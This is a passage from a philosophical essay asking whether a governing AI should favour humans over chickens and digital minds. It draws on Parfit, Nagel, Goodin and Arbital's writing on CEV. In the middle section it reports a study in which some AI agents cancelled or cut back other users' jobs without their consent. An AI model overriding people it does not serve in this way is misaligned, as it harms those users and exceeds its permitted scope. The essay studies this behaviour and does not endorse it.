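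A governing AI that chose for both Ann and Ben would have even less excuse, because it wouldn't have to guess what the other parent would do and would have no special love for one child to overcome. Ann and Ben each want their own child to do well, and 10 is better than 5 for both children, so even an AI that cared only about satisfying the parents' partial wishes would give each child 10. Ann may want to give her child some things herself, such as bedtime stories, but the AI could respect that by freeing up her evenings.

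Two parents will rarely face exactly this choice, but Parfit thinks larger groups face similar ones all the time. His examples include poor fishermen who are overfishing the sea. Each can feed his own children slightly better by catching as much as he can, whatever the others do, but if they all do this, all their children go hungry.

Suppose that 100 parents can each either give their own child 5 units or contribute 10 units to be shared equally among all 100 children. If nobody contributes, each child gets 5. If everyone does, each gets 10. If 60 contribute, their children get 6 each and the other 40 children get 11. Parfit suggests that a parent ought to contribute if she expects enough others to contribute that the contributors' children will be better off than if nobody had. Here that takes at least 51 contributors. A governing AI could skip this calculation and have everyone contribute.

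This casts doubt on the scale test's starting assumption that a billion people may each make others lose 10 units to avoid losing 1 themselves. If those losses fall evenly on the same billion people, each gains 1 and loses 10, so they would all be 9 units better off if nobody did it. Parfit thinks it is a mistake to look only at the effects of each person's act and ignore the effects of what they all do together. So if an AI shouldn't make that choice for a billion people, perhaps they shouldn't make it separately either.

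### Beings who are nobody's favourites

Parfit's argument gives a governing AI good reason to be even-handed among humans in cases like these. It gives much less reason to extend this to beings whom nobody favours, because it applies only where *everyone* in some group would achieve their own moral aims better by being less partial. He considers a simpler theory, on which each of us should try to achieve everybody's moral aims, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. Some people would do worse under it, and he compares them to the rich and powerful who have bodyguards and servants and could happily accept a world in which nobody helped strangers in distress.

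If the example also includes an orphan, Ann and Ben could each give her 20 units, but neither has any special tie to her. An AI that served only their wishes would still give their own children 10 each and the orphan nothing. Giving her 40 would do twice as much good in total, but it wouldn't advance either parent's aims, so the argument can't show that the AI must do it.

Farmed chickens are in much the same position as the orphan. When humans stop getting in each other's way, they may become more efficient at using everyone else. If the fishermen agree to limit their catch, more fish survive this year, but the purpose is to catch more later. A pet dog does better, since her owner's aims include her welfare. A few people feel that way about chickens too, and an AI that served everyone's wishes would take their attachment into account, but the chickens' welfare would then depend on how many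 such people there were and how much they cared.

Digital minds might have more to offer. If they had loved ones of their own and could make agreements, they and humans might both do better by showing some restraint, and the argument would then cover them. But it would cover them because they could help or obstruct humans. If a governing AI had already prevented digital minds from obstructing humans and could force them to work, humans might have nothing to gain from such a deal.

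### An AI for each person

People could try to avoid these problems by giving everyone an AI that favoured its own user, instead of building a governing AI. Someone who cared about chickens would then have a capable assistant to help protect them.

But Ann and Ben's problem would recur. Parfit makes this point with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if neither does. He imagines that their lawyers choose for them. If each lawyer puts their own client first, both clients end up worse off than if neither lawyer had. The same would be true if AI systems chose in place of the lawyers.

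*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements using up to five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. It used 77 scenarios in which people shared something that couldn't satisfy them all. Researchers drew on one overnight budget for AI use, programmers needed their fixes tested before a deadline, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and groups ordered food or arranged trips together. In some runs, a single AI, called the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each person had their own AI, and these AIs either could or couldn't message each other.

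The coordinator usually did better. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator got 64% of the best achievable value out of the research budget, while separate AIs got 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. In the programmers' task it reached 92%, against 81% for separate AIs with messaging. The clinic task required booking the urgent patient in time and finding a new slot for whoever had to make way. The coordinator did both 84% of the time and the separate AIs 71%. Oddly, Opus 5's separate AIs did better at the clinic when they couldn't message each other. In the group orders and trips, one person in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and coordinators honoured it about twice as often as separate AIs did.

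Only some of this looks like the problem that Parfit's lawyers have. Many of the AIs failed to act at all, rather than fighting for their users. As the teams sharing the research budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the AI that placed the order was nearly always sent the special request, but it had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it committed. Some GPT and Qwen agents did override other users' interests, cancelling or cutting back their jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, though the runs in which this happened usually scored higher overall.

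Better instructions closed much of the gap, and sometimes reversed it. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told each AI not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The separate Opus 5 AIs then succeeded 95% of the time, better than the coordinator had done without those instructions. Adding a lead AI to direct the others also helped with the research budget. But AIs that belong to different people may not have a lead or shared instructions when they run into each other.

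So a world of partial AIs would probably need some common rules, and people would still have to decide whose interests those rules should protect. The experiment can't inform that decision, because it measured outcomes only for people with a claim on the shared resource. Its scores also don't capture an advantage that separate AIs have for outsiders. If 2 billion people objected to the sheds, 2 billion AIs would be working against the sheds, whereas under a single governing AI the objectors would have only the influence its makers had left them.

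### When humans could lose everything

Greater power doesn't always weaken the case for partiality, because it can also raise what humans stand to lose. A governing AI that was impartial in the wrong way might sacrifice humanity, whereas a person who gives impartially to charity might only give up a holiday.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Such minds might run thousands of times faster than a human brain, feel more intense pleasure or need much less to stay alive. If they existed, simple utilitarianism would require us to give them everything we have and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful.

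Less extreme principles could also endanger humans. If a government paid every mind the same basic income and digital minds multiplied very quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to live while still being enough for a digital mind.

An ordinary permission to favour humans might not be enough to prevent this. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, which is 120 months of life against one. If the AI otherwise counted each month equally, it would have to give the human's month a weight above 120 to let her keep the energy, and with a weight of 10 it would let her die.

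Few people would accept that, and a theory can rule it out without mentioning species. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good, often include a rule that people needn't give away everything they own and that nobody else may give it away for them. Such a rule would protect a digital mind's energy just as it protects a human's.

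The danger is therefore a good reason to guarantee human survival, whether through a rule of this kind or through loyalty to a species under threat, but not to give extra weight to everything humans want.

### A small share of a much richer world

Digital minds could also make the world so rich that favouring humans would barely reduce total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be over 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, from an ordinary human perspective.

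The second figure is high because so much wealth might be involved. If the world became a million times richer, 0.01% of its wealth would be a hundred times everything humanity has today. Keeping the rest would make humans another ten thousand times richer, but it is hard to see what most of them would do with the extra money. The 90% is a guess, and people who care about being in charge, or about having more than others, might put it much lower.

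The split is a form of partiality that even a committed impartialist might accept. Super-beneficiaries give up very little. Shulman and Bostrom recommend it partly as a hedge in case either side is wrong about morality, and partly to avoid conflict. They think the harder problem is making the split last, since digital minds would vastly outnumber humans and could take back the 0.01%. One solution would be to create a large majority of happy digital minds that wanted to keep the agreement. But it may be wrong to engineer minds to consent, an objection close to Schwitzgebel's complaint about Klara.

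Dividing up resources also doesn't settle what each side may do with its share, and farmers currently treat chickens as resources. If humans became a hundred times richer and ate proportionally more meat, they would slaughter 7 trillion animals a year instead of 70 billion. Shulman and Bostrom say an agreement should limit the mass production of misery, even if this leaves humans somewhat worse off. They are mainly thinking of digital minds, but the same limit could apply to animal farming, and people that rich could easily afford to make cultured meat taste better.

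## Why public power is held to stricter impartiality

A mother may pay for a tutor to help her son pass an exam, but if she is also the examiner, she may not give him an extra mark. The extra mark might do very little damage, perhaps depriving another candidate of a prize, whereas the money for the tutor could have changed a poorer child's life. People expect anyone who holds an office to be impartial even when favouritism there would do less harm than favouritism at home, so harm can't fully explain the stricter standard. The same expectation would apply to a governing AI, which would hold the most powerful office there has ever been.

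### A police officer and her son

Perhaps love gives people reasons only in some parts of their lives. Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, calls such reasons "scope restricted". For example, you have a special reason to support a fellow union member in a pay dispute, but not to help him refinance his mortgage. If motherhood were like union membership, an examiner's reasons to favour her son might not apply in the exam hall.

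Davis thinks parents' reasons are much wider than this, covering a child's health, education, happiness and nearly everything else. He describes a police officer whose son has committed a serious crime. She has as much reason as any mother to protect him, but her duties as an officer either silence that reason or greatly outweigh it. Those duties would no longer stand in her way if she retired. Davis isn't sure whether they silence her reason or outweigh it, but if she may let her son off a speeding ticket, the reason must still count for something while she is on duty.

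A governing AI would never retire, so if its office came with duties of impartiality like a police officer's, even an AI that loved humans could never set those duties aside and put humans first. Its makers might reply that they decide what the office requires, and that they could give the AI a duty to put humans first, just as bodyguards have a duty to put one person first.

### Where officials' duties come from

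In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, Nagel asks how far a job can change what someone is permitted to do. He wrote the essay in the 1970s, when officials he held responsible for murderous policies in Vietnam had gone on to run the World Bank and the Ford Foundation. People seemed to blame the offices rather than the men who held them.

Public morality may derive from private morality, with an official's special duties working like promises. Someone who becomes defence secretary takes on an obligation to use her power mainly for her country's benefit. Nagel thinks this explains a good deal, but he adds that such obligations have limits. A hit man can't acquire a duty to kill indebted gamblers by signing a contract with the Mafia. Nobody can commit herself to serving her own children in complete disregard of everyone else. The defence secretary's job doesn't relax the ban on harming foreigners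 either. So the makers of a governing AI can't give it a duty to keep the chicken sheds open just by writing one into its job description.

The comparison with promises also doesn't explain why officials in very different jobs have to be more impartial than private people and focus more on results. If their duties came only from what each had agreed to, it would be odd for so many to have agreed to the same things.

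Nagel concludes that neither public nor private morality derives wholly from the other and that both draw on a common source. People care about what happens, which gives them reason to bring about the best results overall. They also care about what they themselves do. This second concern rules out certain ways of treating others and leaves each person room for a life of her own. In private life, the two concerns together mean that people mustn't harm others and should help those in serious distress, but may otherwise get on with their lives.

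The same two concerns give a different result when applied to a government. Nagel writes, "Institutions are not persons and do not have private lives." A tax office has no family, so morality needn't leave it room to favour one. Governments also usually have a monopoly on certain kinds of power. For both reasons, he thinks they must give equal treatment to the people in the population they deal with.

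Nagel illustrates the difference with taxation. Someone who earns $2,000 a year commits robbery if he uses a gun to take the wallet of someone who earns $100,000. But Nagel thinks the government can legitimately tax part of the richer person's salary to pay for the poorer person's health care. He doesn't believe a tax system can be broken down into individual acts that private people would be allowed to perform.

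The transfer argument, which starts from what a parent may do and ends with what a ruler may do, has a serious problem if the rules for rulers don't come from the rules for parents. A parent's permission to favour her child would then be no evidence that a ruler may favour anyone. The AI's makers would need a separate argument for a partial ruler, and they would have lost their best one, because private people may be partial largely so that they can have lives of their own.

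A defender of human-favouring AI could reply that if governments may tax and conscript people, which no private person may do, perhaps they may also treat animals in ways no private person may. But Nagel gives officials more freedom in choosing means so that they can achieve important results for large numbers of people, and he thinks the strongest limits still apply to them. Requiring farmers to close their sheds, and compensating them, would be a fairly ordinary use of this freedom, but confining 70 billion animals for slightly better meals would not.

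Nagel says he is only outlining his view and mostly not defending the moral opinions behind it. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick, who compared taxation to forced labour, would reject the view. But they would hardly be more welcoming to a governing AI, since nobody could opt out of its decisions.

### A giant among ordinary people

Most institutions serve only some people. Nagel mentions a world government as the limiting case, since it would have to serve everyone. A governing AI would be in the same position, because there would be no foreign population whose interests it could leave to another government.

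In a footnote, he imagines a giant with immense power who lives among millions of ordinary people. He doubts that the giant would have to act mainly on impersonal grounds, because the giant would presumably have a personal life that made claims on him. A state is the nearest thing we have to such a giant, but it has no personal life that could make such claims.

The giant has as much power as a state, so Nagel apparently doesn't think that power alone requires strict impartiality. This fits the earlier finding that the AI's reach isn't by itself a good objection to its partiality. An AI with friends and projects might, like the giant, be entitled to spend some of its time on them, whereas an AI with no welfare would be like the state.

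But unlike the giant's neighbours, who didn't choose to have a giant, the makers of a governing AI can choose what sort of ruler to build, and a ruler with a personal life would have less time for everyone else. The giant is also free to look after his own friends, which gives the makers no reason to expect special treatment for humans in general.

People already see the appeal of officials with no personal ties, but such officials can still be partial. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Albania's government has said that it put an AI agent in charge of public procurement, with the title of minister, as part of a campaign against corruption. An AI has no relatives to favour and would never take a bribe, but if it counted human interests 20 times, it would still keep the sheds open. Nagel gives a similar warning about human officials, who may feel that not enriching themselves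 excuses whatever else they do in office.

### Officials as utilitarians

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that the qualities that make utilitarianism unattractive in private life make it suitable for officials, who "must not play favorites". Critics complain that utilitarianism is impersonal and calculating. Few people want a friend like that, but most do want a health minister to work out how many lives a new hospital would save, and to ignore the fact that her brother lives nearby.

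He also thinks officials can avoid the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much. Someone who gives to the poor while her neighbours give nothing may end up doing their share as well as her own. A government can make everyone contribute, so each person has to give less.

Officials usually have to act through general rules, because they know averages and not individual cases. Goodin's example is a seat belt law, which saves many lives, although a few people die because their belts trap them in burning cars. Nobody can tell in advance who those people will be. A governing AI might sometimes be able to tell, and could exempt them. It would still have some reason to keep to general rules, since people need to know what it will require of them. But knowing more about individuals wouldn't give it a reason to favour some of them over others.

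Leland Yeager, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, doubted that private and public ethics differ as much as Goodin thinks, because sound ethics relies on rules, principles and good character in both. Goodin also relies on elections to keep officials working for the public's long-term interests. Yeager suspected that Goodin didn't know the work of public choice economists such as James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who study politicians as people with interests of their own.

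The public choice objection is a good reason to doubt that officials *will* be impartial, but it doesn't show that they needn't be. For animals, the problem is worse than Yeager suggests, because they can't vote against a minister who neglects them. An AI might have no career to protect, but its makers would, and they would choose its goals.

### Room for private favourites

A governing AI could be impartial without needing the people it governs to be impartial too. People might worry that it would force impartiality on them, and that it might object, for example, to parents paying for their own child's piano lessons while any other child was hungry.

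John Rawls argued in 1955 that utilitarians could support practices in which people don't reason as utilitarians. Nagel extends the point to his own, more complicated morality. He describes a moral division of labour, in which public institutions look after everyone impartially so that private people can concentrate on their own lives. He also counts the freedom to live without constantly serving the general good among the goods institutions should provide.

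Nagel developed this idea in his 1991 book *Equality and Partiality*. According to Cohen's (1993) review, Nagel thinks each of us sees the world from two standpoints. From the personal standpoint, your own child matters most to you. From the impersonal one, you can see that other children matter just as much, and that their parents feel about them as you do about yours. For Nagel, a political system is legitimate only if nobody living under it could reasonably reject its principles, assuming they want to find principles that everyone could accept. People could reasonably reject a system that neglected their interests or demanded too much of them.

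The British philosopher Brian Barry distinguished first-order impartiality, which means being impartial in each choice, from second-order impartiality, which means being impartial when choosing the rules. Rules chosen impartially may still let people make partial choices. Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* notes that Barry used the distinction to show that familiar objections to act utilitarianism, which judges every act by its results, don't apply to his view. According to Pelligra, in *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128*, Barry's impartiality requires people to treat nobody as worth more than anyone else when they design their institutions, but it doesn't require them to be altruists or give up their identities.

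Suppose, in the case of Ann, Ben and the orphan again, that an impartial AI has 45 units to distribute. It could spend 10 on each of the three children and give 5 each to Ann, Ben and whoever looks after the orphan, to use as they like. Ann will probably spend her 5 on her own child. The AI is still impartial even though Ann isn't, because it has given all three adults the same freedom and made sure that no child depends entirely on being someone's favourite.

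People could therefore live under an impartial governing AI and still love their families, support their local football team and leave their savings to their friends. This removes one of the more attractive reasons for building an AI that favours humans, because people who want to keep their freedom to favour their own can ask for a rule that protects it.

A defender might propose instead that every species may put its own members first. That rule would be impartial only in appearance, because chickens could do nothing with the permission, just as poor people could do nothing with a law that let everyone hire a private army.

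Some people would say that closing the sheds forces a contested moral opinion on everyone. Nagel's *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (2009) explains that liberals try not to use state power to enforce controversial moral views, including their own. For example, some people believe abortion is wrong but don't think their reasons justify banning it. A meat-eater could ask for the same restraint from anyone who thinks chickens matter as much as people.

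The request is reasonable, but a governing AI can't avoid taking a side. If it keeps the sheds open, it acts on the equally contested view that the animals' suffering matters less than the taste of the meat. Restraint is also easier to justify when people disagree about how to live their own lives than when they disagree about whom they may kill, and Nagel himself calls abortion a difficult case.

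One weakness of the division of labour is that institutions depend on the people who live under them. Cohen reports Nagel's worry that democratic politics encourages people to use public institutions for private ends. If enough voters care only about their own children, they won't pay for other people's. A governing AI might be able to keep its institutions impartial without voters' support, but only because nobody could stop it, which would be frightening if it had the wrong idea of impartiality.

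### Why states may favour their citizens

France spends far more on French schools than on schools in Chad, and most people think it should. If a government may favour its citizens, perhaps a governing AI may favour humans. Even Nagel says a state may put its own people first, "though not at any cost whatever to the rest of the world".

Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, defends this favouritism by arguing that a shared national identity is valuable in itself and helps people pursue projects such as democracy and social justice together. He holds that special duties to compatriots are part of what makes a nation an ethical community, but that they have to be balanced against duties to the rest of the world, including respecting human rights and dealing fairly with other nations. *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* discusses Nils Holtug's objection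 that people have personal relations with only a tiny fraction of their compatriots. They have personal relations with an even smaller fraction of humanity.

Davis thinks that people can have reasons to favour compatriots they have never met, but mainly when they act through institutions they share. Suppose a plane crashes on a desert island and the survivors come from many countries. If you control some of the food, you have no special reason to give it to the survivors who share your nationality. But if your country's navy arrives with room for only some of the survivors, its crew has a reason to take your compatriots first, which the crew of a fishing boat from the same country would not have.

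A navy that rescues its own citizens first is easier to accept when other ships may come for everyone else. People might compare a governing AI to a navy that belongs to humanity, because humans built it, but there would be no other governing AI to help those it put second.

Davis adds that outsiders can make nationality matter. If terrorists attack tourists for coming from a particular country, the victims have reason to stand by one another as compatriots. Chickens have not attacked people for being human, but if digital minds did, species loyalty might likewise matter much more than it does now.

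#### A duty that everyone has, divided up

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, begins with the awkward fact that in some ways states must treat foreigners *better* than their own citizens. Under the international law he describes, a state may conscript its citizens but not foreigners. It may also let a factory's fumes harm people at home, or dam a river to the disadvantage of citizens downstream, but it may not do either to people across the border. Membership seems to give people a stronger claim to help but a weaker claim against harm.

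People impose far greater burdens on farmed animals than any state imposes on its citizens, without giving them the benefits that citizens receive in return. We owe these animals more help if they are members of our society, and should at least stop harming them if they are outsiders.

One way to explain states' special duties is to treat each state as a club for mutual benefit, whose members accept burdens because they share the gains. Goodin objects that such a club would have to admit hard-working foreign residents and expel severely disabled citizens who will never contribute as much as they receive. By the same logic, it might have to admit chickens, which contribute a great deal and get very little back. Most people would be appalled if a state expelled its disabled citizens, so they can't really think of states as clubs of this kind.

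Goodin thinks special duties are general duties that people have divided up. Everyone on a beach has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but they would get in each other's way if they all rushed in, so they appoint a lifeguard. A hospital likewise assigns each patient to a particular doctor, because patients do better that way than if every doctor gave each of them a few minutes. On this view, France looks after the French for much the same reason a doctor looks after the patients on her list.

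Goodin's argument does not support putting one's own first when others have nobody to look after them. If a clerical error leaves a patient off every doctor's list, all the doctors share responsibility for him. Goodin says that all states likewise share responsibility for refugees, whom no state protects. He also thinks that when some states have too few resources to look after their people, the world should redistribute resources or responsibilities. He concludes that in the world as it is, putting compatriots first is often wrong.

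Suppose a hospital has ten doctors, each with 20 patients. A doctor may spend her day on her own 20, because the other 180 have doctors too. If the other nine doctors leave for good, all 200 patients become hers, and she can't ignore 180 of them just because they used to be on somebody else's list. A governing AI would be in the same position as the remaining doctor. If Goodin is right, the reasons that let France favour the French would require the AI to look after everyone to whom people have general duties.

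Miller's view leaves more room for partiality. The Welsh could still value being Welsh under a governing AI, and the AI could let them run their own schools and broadcast in their own language. But the AI would have authority over all nations, much as a government has authority over families. To justify its favouring humans, someone would have to show that humanity is itself a community like a nation, yet eight billion people have no common language and few common projects. Even a nation has to respect the basic rights of outsiders, though Miller writes about *human* rights, so extending that limit to animals would take a further argument.

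Comparing humanity with a nation also overlooks where the outsiders live. Most of the foreigners whom France leaves to other governments live outside France, but the chickens would live under the AI's rule, in sheds that it allowed farmers to run. They would be more like foreign residents than people abroad. Goodin notes that international law requires states to protect foreign residents' persons and property to a minimum standard, even if those states don't protect their own citizens that well.

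### When a ruler does nothing

A governing AI could perhaps say that it isn't harming the chickens, because farmers run the sheds and it merely fails to stop them. A private person who doesn't eat meat can say something similar, since she has no duty to spend her life closing farms.

Goodin argues that the best excuses for individuals don't work for governments. A person may have no duty to relieve poverty alone, because the task is too big, her efforts may clash with other people's, and nobody has assigned it to her. The state can solve these coordination problems by assigning tasks and making everyone do their share, so it has a duty to act for the same reasons that each citizen is excused. Similarly, one shopper who gives up chicken barely changes how much is eaten, and she can't make cultured meat available worldwide, whereas a governing AI can reduce chicken consumption and supply cultured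 meat to everyone at the same time.

Nagel also gives rulers less room for this excuse. As Cohen explains, Nagel denies that there is a fundamental moral difference between what a state does and what it allows in matters such as income, health and education. On his view, if a different policy would have left people better off, the state is responsible for the difference. Leaving an arrangement alone therefore needs as much justification as changing it.

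The law doesn't always require public bodies to protect people. Cohen mentions a 1989 case in which a social service agency had failed to protect a boy from his violent father. The US Supreme Court held that the relevant part of the Constitution forbids states to deprive people of life or liberty, but doesn't require them to provide protective services. Courts have practical reasons to be cautious, since an overworked agency can't watch every family. A governing AI that ran the whole economy couldn't plausibly claim the same limitation about the chicken industry, because it would be running that industry too.

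Nagel's claim is about the social and economic system that shapes people's prospects, and he accepts that the difference between doing and allowing matters elsewhere. It therefore does not make the AI responsible for every gazelle that a lion eats. The sheds are part of the economy because they depend on property law, food standards and a supply of grain, all of which the AI would control. Lions existed long before economies did. An AI that left lions alone would still be making a choice, but it could defend that choice by citing the risk of making things worse. It would have a much weaker defence for keeping the sheds, because it would know how to replace them and what people would lose if it did.

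If letting farmers confine chickens counts as something the AI does, the AI can't avoid the ban on harming by leaving the confinement to farmers. Someone could still argue that the ban doesn't protect chickens, but that argument wouldn't depend on the claim that the AI is merely failing to help them.

### Impartial among whom?

Most of these philosophers were writing about impartiality between people. Nagel wants institutions to be acceptable to each person, and Goodin describes modern utilitarians as maximising the satisfactions "of people, somehow specified". Someone could therefore accept everything they say about officials and still want a governing AI to favour humans. We expect a judge to be impartial between the two sides in her court, but we don't expect her to give a defendant's dog the same weight as the defendant. Perhaps a governing AI should likewise favour humans over other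 beings while remaining impartial among humans.

Whether a government's duty of impartiality extends to animals depends on whether the reasons for it apply only to humans, and several don't. A government has no private life, whoever its decisions affect. It has a monopoly of force over the animals within its borders as well as the people. Goodin's account of special duties applies to anyone we have general duties towards, and few people think we have none towards animals. If an owner has beaten his dog, a judge shouldn't let him off because she likes him, even though she doesn't have to let the dog give evidence.

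Nagel's test of legitimacy is harder to extend to animals, because a chicken can't accept or reject a principle. But neither can a baby, and few people would call a state legitimate if it neglected babies. Somebody has to consider what a baby could object to on its own behalf, and people could do the same for a chicken. They might disagree about what a chicken could reasonably reject, but a lifetime in a crowded shed so that people can eat slightly better meals seems a strong candidate. Digital minds that could reason and argue would fit the test as it stands.

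An impartial AI could still rank people above chickens, but only for reasons that apply to everyone, and "they are ours" isn't one.

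## Agreement among humans as a reason to leave other beings out

A defender of human-favouring AI could appeal to the need for agreement among humans, without arguing about who matters more. Billions of people have conflicting values. If every group tried to load its own values into a governing AI, they might fight over it, or race to finish one first and make fatal mistakes. They could avoid this by agreeing to give every living person a say. Chickens would get no say because people don't need their agreement to keep the peace, not because anyone had ranked them below humans.

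This defence doesn't depend on what a parent may do for a child, so it can hold even if the transfer argument fails. It is also a large part of the case for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would do what living humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and thought longer. Arbital compares people with different values to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with a compromise between the two, but both might accept one that worked out the answer from the evidence. An animal advocate may find this comparison less persuasive, because she thinks a method that consults only humans ignores most of the evidence.

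### Why not include mammals?

Arbital gives three replies to people who want the AI to extrapolate the wishes of all mammals. One is that we could be wrong to think mammals matter. If we are right, most people would see it on reflection, and an AI that extrapolated only human wishes would look after mammals on our behalf. But an AI built to extrapolate mammals' wishes too would keep doing so even if we were wrong.

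This assumes that human reflection determines which beings should get a say. Arbital openly accepts that if people wouldn't choose on reflection to give mammals a say, then doing so wasn't right. Someone who thinks a pig's agony is bad whatever humans come to believe has no reason to agree. Moret adds that doubt about whether a being can suffer is a poor reason to leave it out, because a reasonable chance that it can is already a reason to consider its interests.

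Another reply is that mammals' extrapolated wishes might be terrible, since nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it understood everything the AI knows. Arbital describes a scenario in which the animals outvote humans and choose to rule as "God-Emperors" over other, suffering animals. Moret answers that the victims would have votes too, and that a wish to escape agony is probably the strongest wish any being can have. That helps with the fear of mass suffering, but humans might still worry about losing every other vote. The reply also only counts against giving animals a say, because an AI could give weight to a squirrel's welfare without acting on its extrapolated wishes.

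The remaining reply is about fairness between people. Some people care about animals and others don't, and they need terms that both can accept. Arbital suggests something like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which everyone gets an equal share of influence to use on whatever they care about most. An animal advocate may use her share to protect animals, but she can't have that protection built in before the bargaining starts, because the programmers have no more reason to listen to her than to someone who doesn't care about them.

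Arbital calls this reply particularly important, because the other two would also let the AI's makers ignore the rest of humanity. Imagine that 50 people build the AI and extrapolate only their own wishes. They could say that including everyone else might be a mistake, and that if it is right, their own extrapolated wishes will lead the AI to do it. They could also say that the wishes of the other eight billion people might lead to something terrible. But they can't say that those eight billion will accept being left out. The case for including all humans but no animals therefore rests on people's ability to protest, withdraw their support or start a fight if they are excluded, which other mammals can't do.

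The terms may also be less fair between people than they look. Say each person has 100 votes. Maya uses 60 to protect chickens and has 40 left for everything else she wants, while her neighbour uses all 100 on himself. That is reasonable if protecting chickens is Maya's hobby. But if keeping chickens in sheds wrongs them, she is giving up votes to stop something her neighbour had no right to do. Britain made a similar bargain in the 1830s, when it paid slave owners £20 million and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. The payment helped end slavery in most of the empire, so it may have been worth making, but few people now would call it just.

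### What a small minority can buy

Arbital expresses the hope that a small minority who care strongly about animals could protect them through this kind of bargaining. Their success would depend on how much each side has at stake.

Suppose 95 out of 100 people gain 1 unit each from a practice that hurts animals, while the other 5 hate it and lose 30 units each. A straight vote would keep the practice by 95 to 5. But the total gain is 95 units and the total loss is 150, so if people can pay each other, the 5 could pay the others 1.2 units each to stop. This would cost the 5 a total of 114 units, or about 23 each, which is better than losing 30. The 95 would be better off too.

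Now suppose the 95 gain 10 each, or 950 in total. The five would still offer at most 150, which is about 1.6 for each of the others. Nobody would give up 10 for 1.6, so the practice continues. It would stop only if each of the five minded it more than six times as much, or if 26 of the 100 people objected instead of 5.

These sums leave out the animals' own losses. In the choice about meat, the chickens lose 140 billion units a year if the sheds stay open, but only the human gains and losses are counted. Suppose that 400 million people object to the sheds and the other 7.6 billion gain one unit each from a nicer dinner. If each objector suffers 20 units of distress, their total loss is 8 billion and the sheds close. If each suffers 18 units, the total is 7.2 billion and the sheds stay open.

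Still, an AI that consulted only humans could easily close the sheds where animals are farmed. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a similar reason for hope about digital minds. Even if most people cared little about these minds' welfare, a minority that did care could bargain for it, provided the others had to give up little. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* discusses deals of this kind between rival ideologies, such as animal welfarists and deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake.

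Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Forethought describes a case in which someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat many of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. The more people care about animals, the more anyone can extort from them this way. In the example above, even if the 95 didn't enjoy the practice at all, they could threaten it to extract up to 150 units from the five.

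The outcome can also depend on what happens if talks fail. Bostrom's original parliament assumed that without a deal, a randomly chosen member would become dictator. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, noticed what this would do if 1% of people genuinely wanted to create a hell for everyone else. Let heaven be worth 1 to each of the others and hell −100. Failing to agree would then be worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

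to them, so they would do slightly better to hand over the entire future in return for a promise of no hell. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

The starting point matters less in the example with 100 people. If the practice were banned by default, the 95 would have to pay the five to lift the ban. Each of the 95 stands to gain 10 units, so they could offer each objector 31 units by contributing less than 2 each. Starting with a ban would change who pays, but the animals would still suffer.

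### "Selfish bastards"

In what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem, 90% of people would still choose, after reflection, to own artificial people and hurt them, and would enjoy it so much that no minority could outbid them. The people who built the AI are in the minority and have to decide whether to let it run.

Arbital concedes that the usual reasons for letting the AI run no longer work. The builders can't appeal to fairness towards the 90%, "because what about being fair to the artificial people who are being hurt?" An animal advocate could ask the same about the chickens. If fairness among humans is not enough to justify an agreement that harms outsiders, it is hard to see why that would hold only when the outsiders are artificial people.

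Under the proposed solution, the AI first works out what everyone would want. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, and lets them vote yes or no on the result for everyone. If they vote no, the AI again works out what everyone would want, but leaves out any part of a person's wishes that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they vote no again, the AI shuts down. Arbital describes this as poetic justice, because someone who thinks it is fine to act unilaterally has little ground to object when the builders unilaterally leave out that part of his wishes.

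But the filter works only if somebody first decides who the "others" are. If they include chickens, it would remove many people's wishes about farming, since humans already have almost unchecked power over chickens and use it to fill sheds with them. If they include only humans, it would keep the farmers' wishes. It would also keep the wishes of someone who respects every human but enslaves artificial people, even though the filter was meant to remove such wishes. The contributors could still vote no, but then artificial people would depend on the goodwill of whoever had helped to build the AI.

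### Babies and uncontacted tribes

If people need to consult only those who can make trouble, they don't need to consult babies. The common view that humans have a special status because they are rational faces a similar difficulty, since infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities are no more rational than animals. Bauer and Svolba call this the challenge of marginal cases.

Arbital proposes that CEV include very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and anyone doctors could revive from frozen storage. It gives four reasons, and most of them apply to animals too.

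Ignoring powerless living people seems like something a jerk would do, and CEV is largely an attempt not to be a jerk. Moret replies that ignoring powerless animals is just as jerkish. It may not feel that way to most people, but in the past, leaving out many powerless humans wouldn't have either.

Babies and tribespeople will also live in the future that the AI shapes. So will animals.

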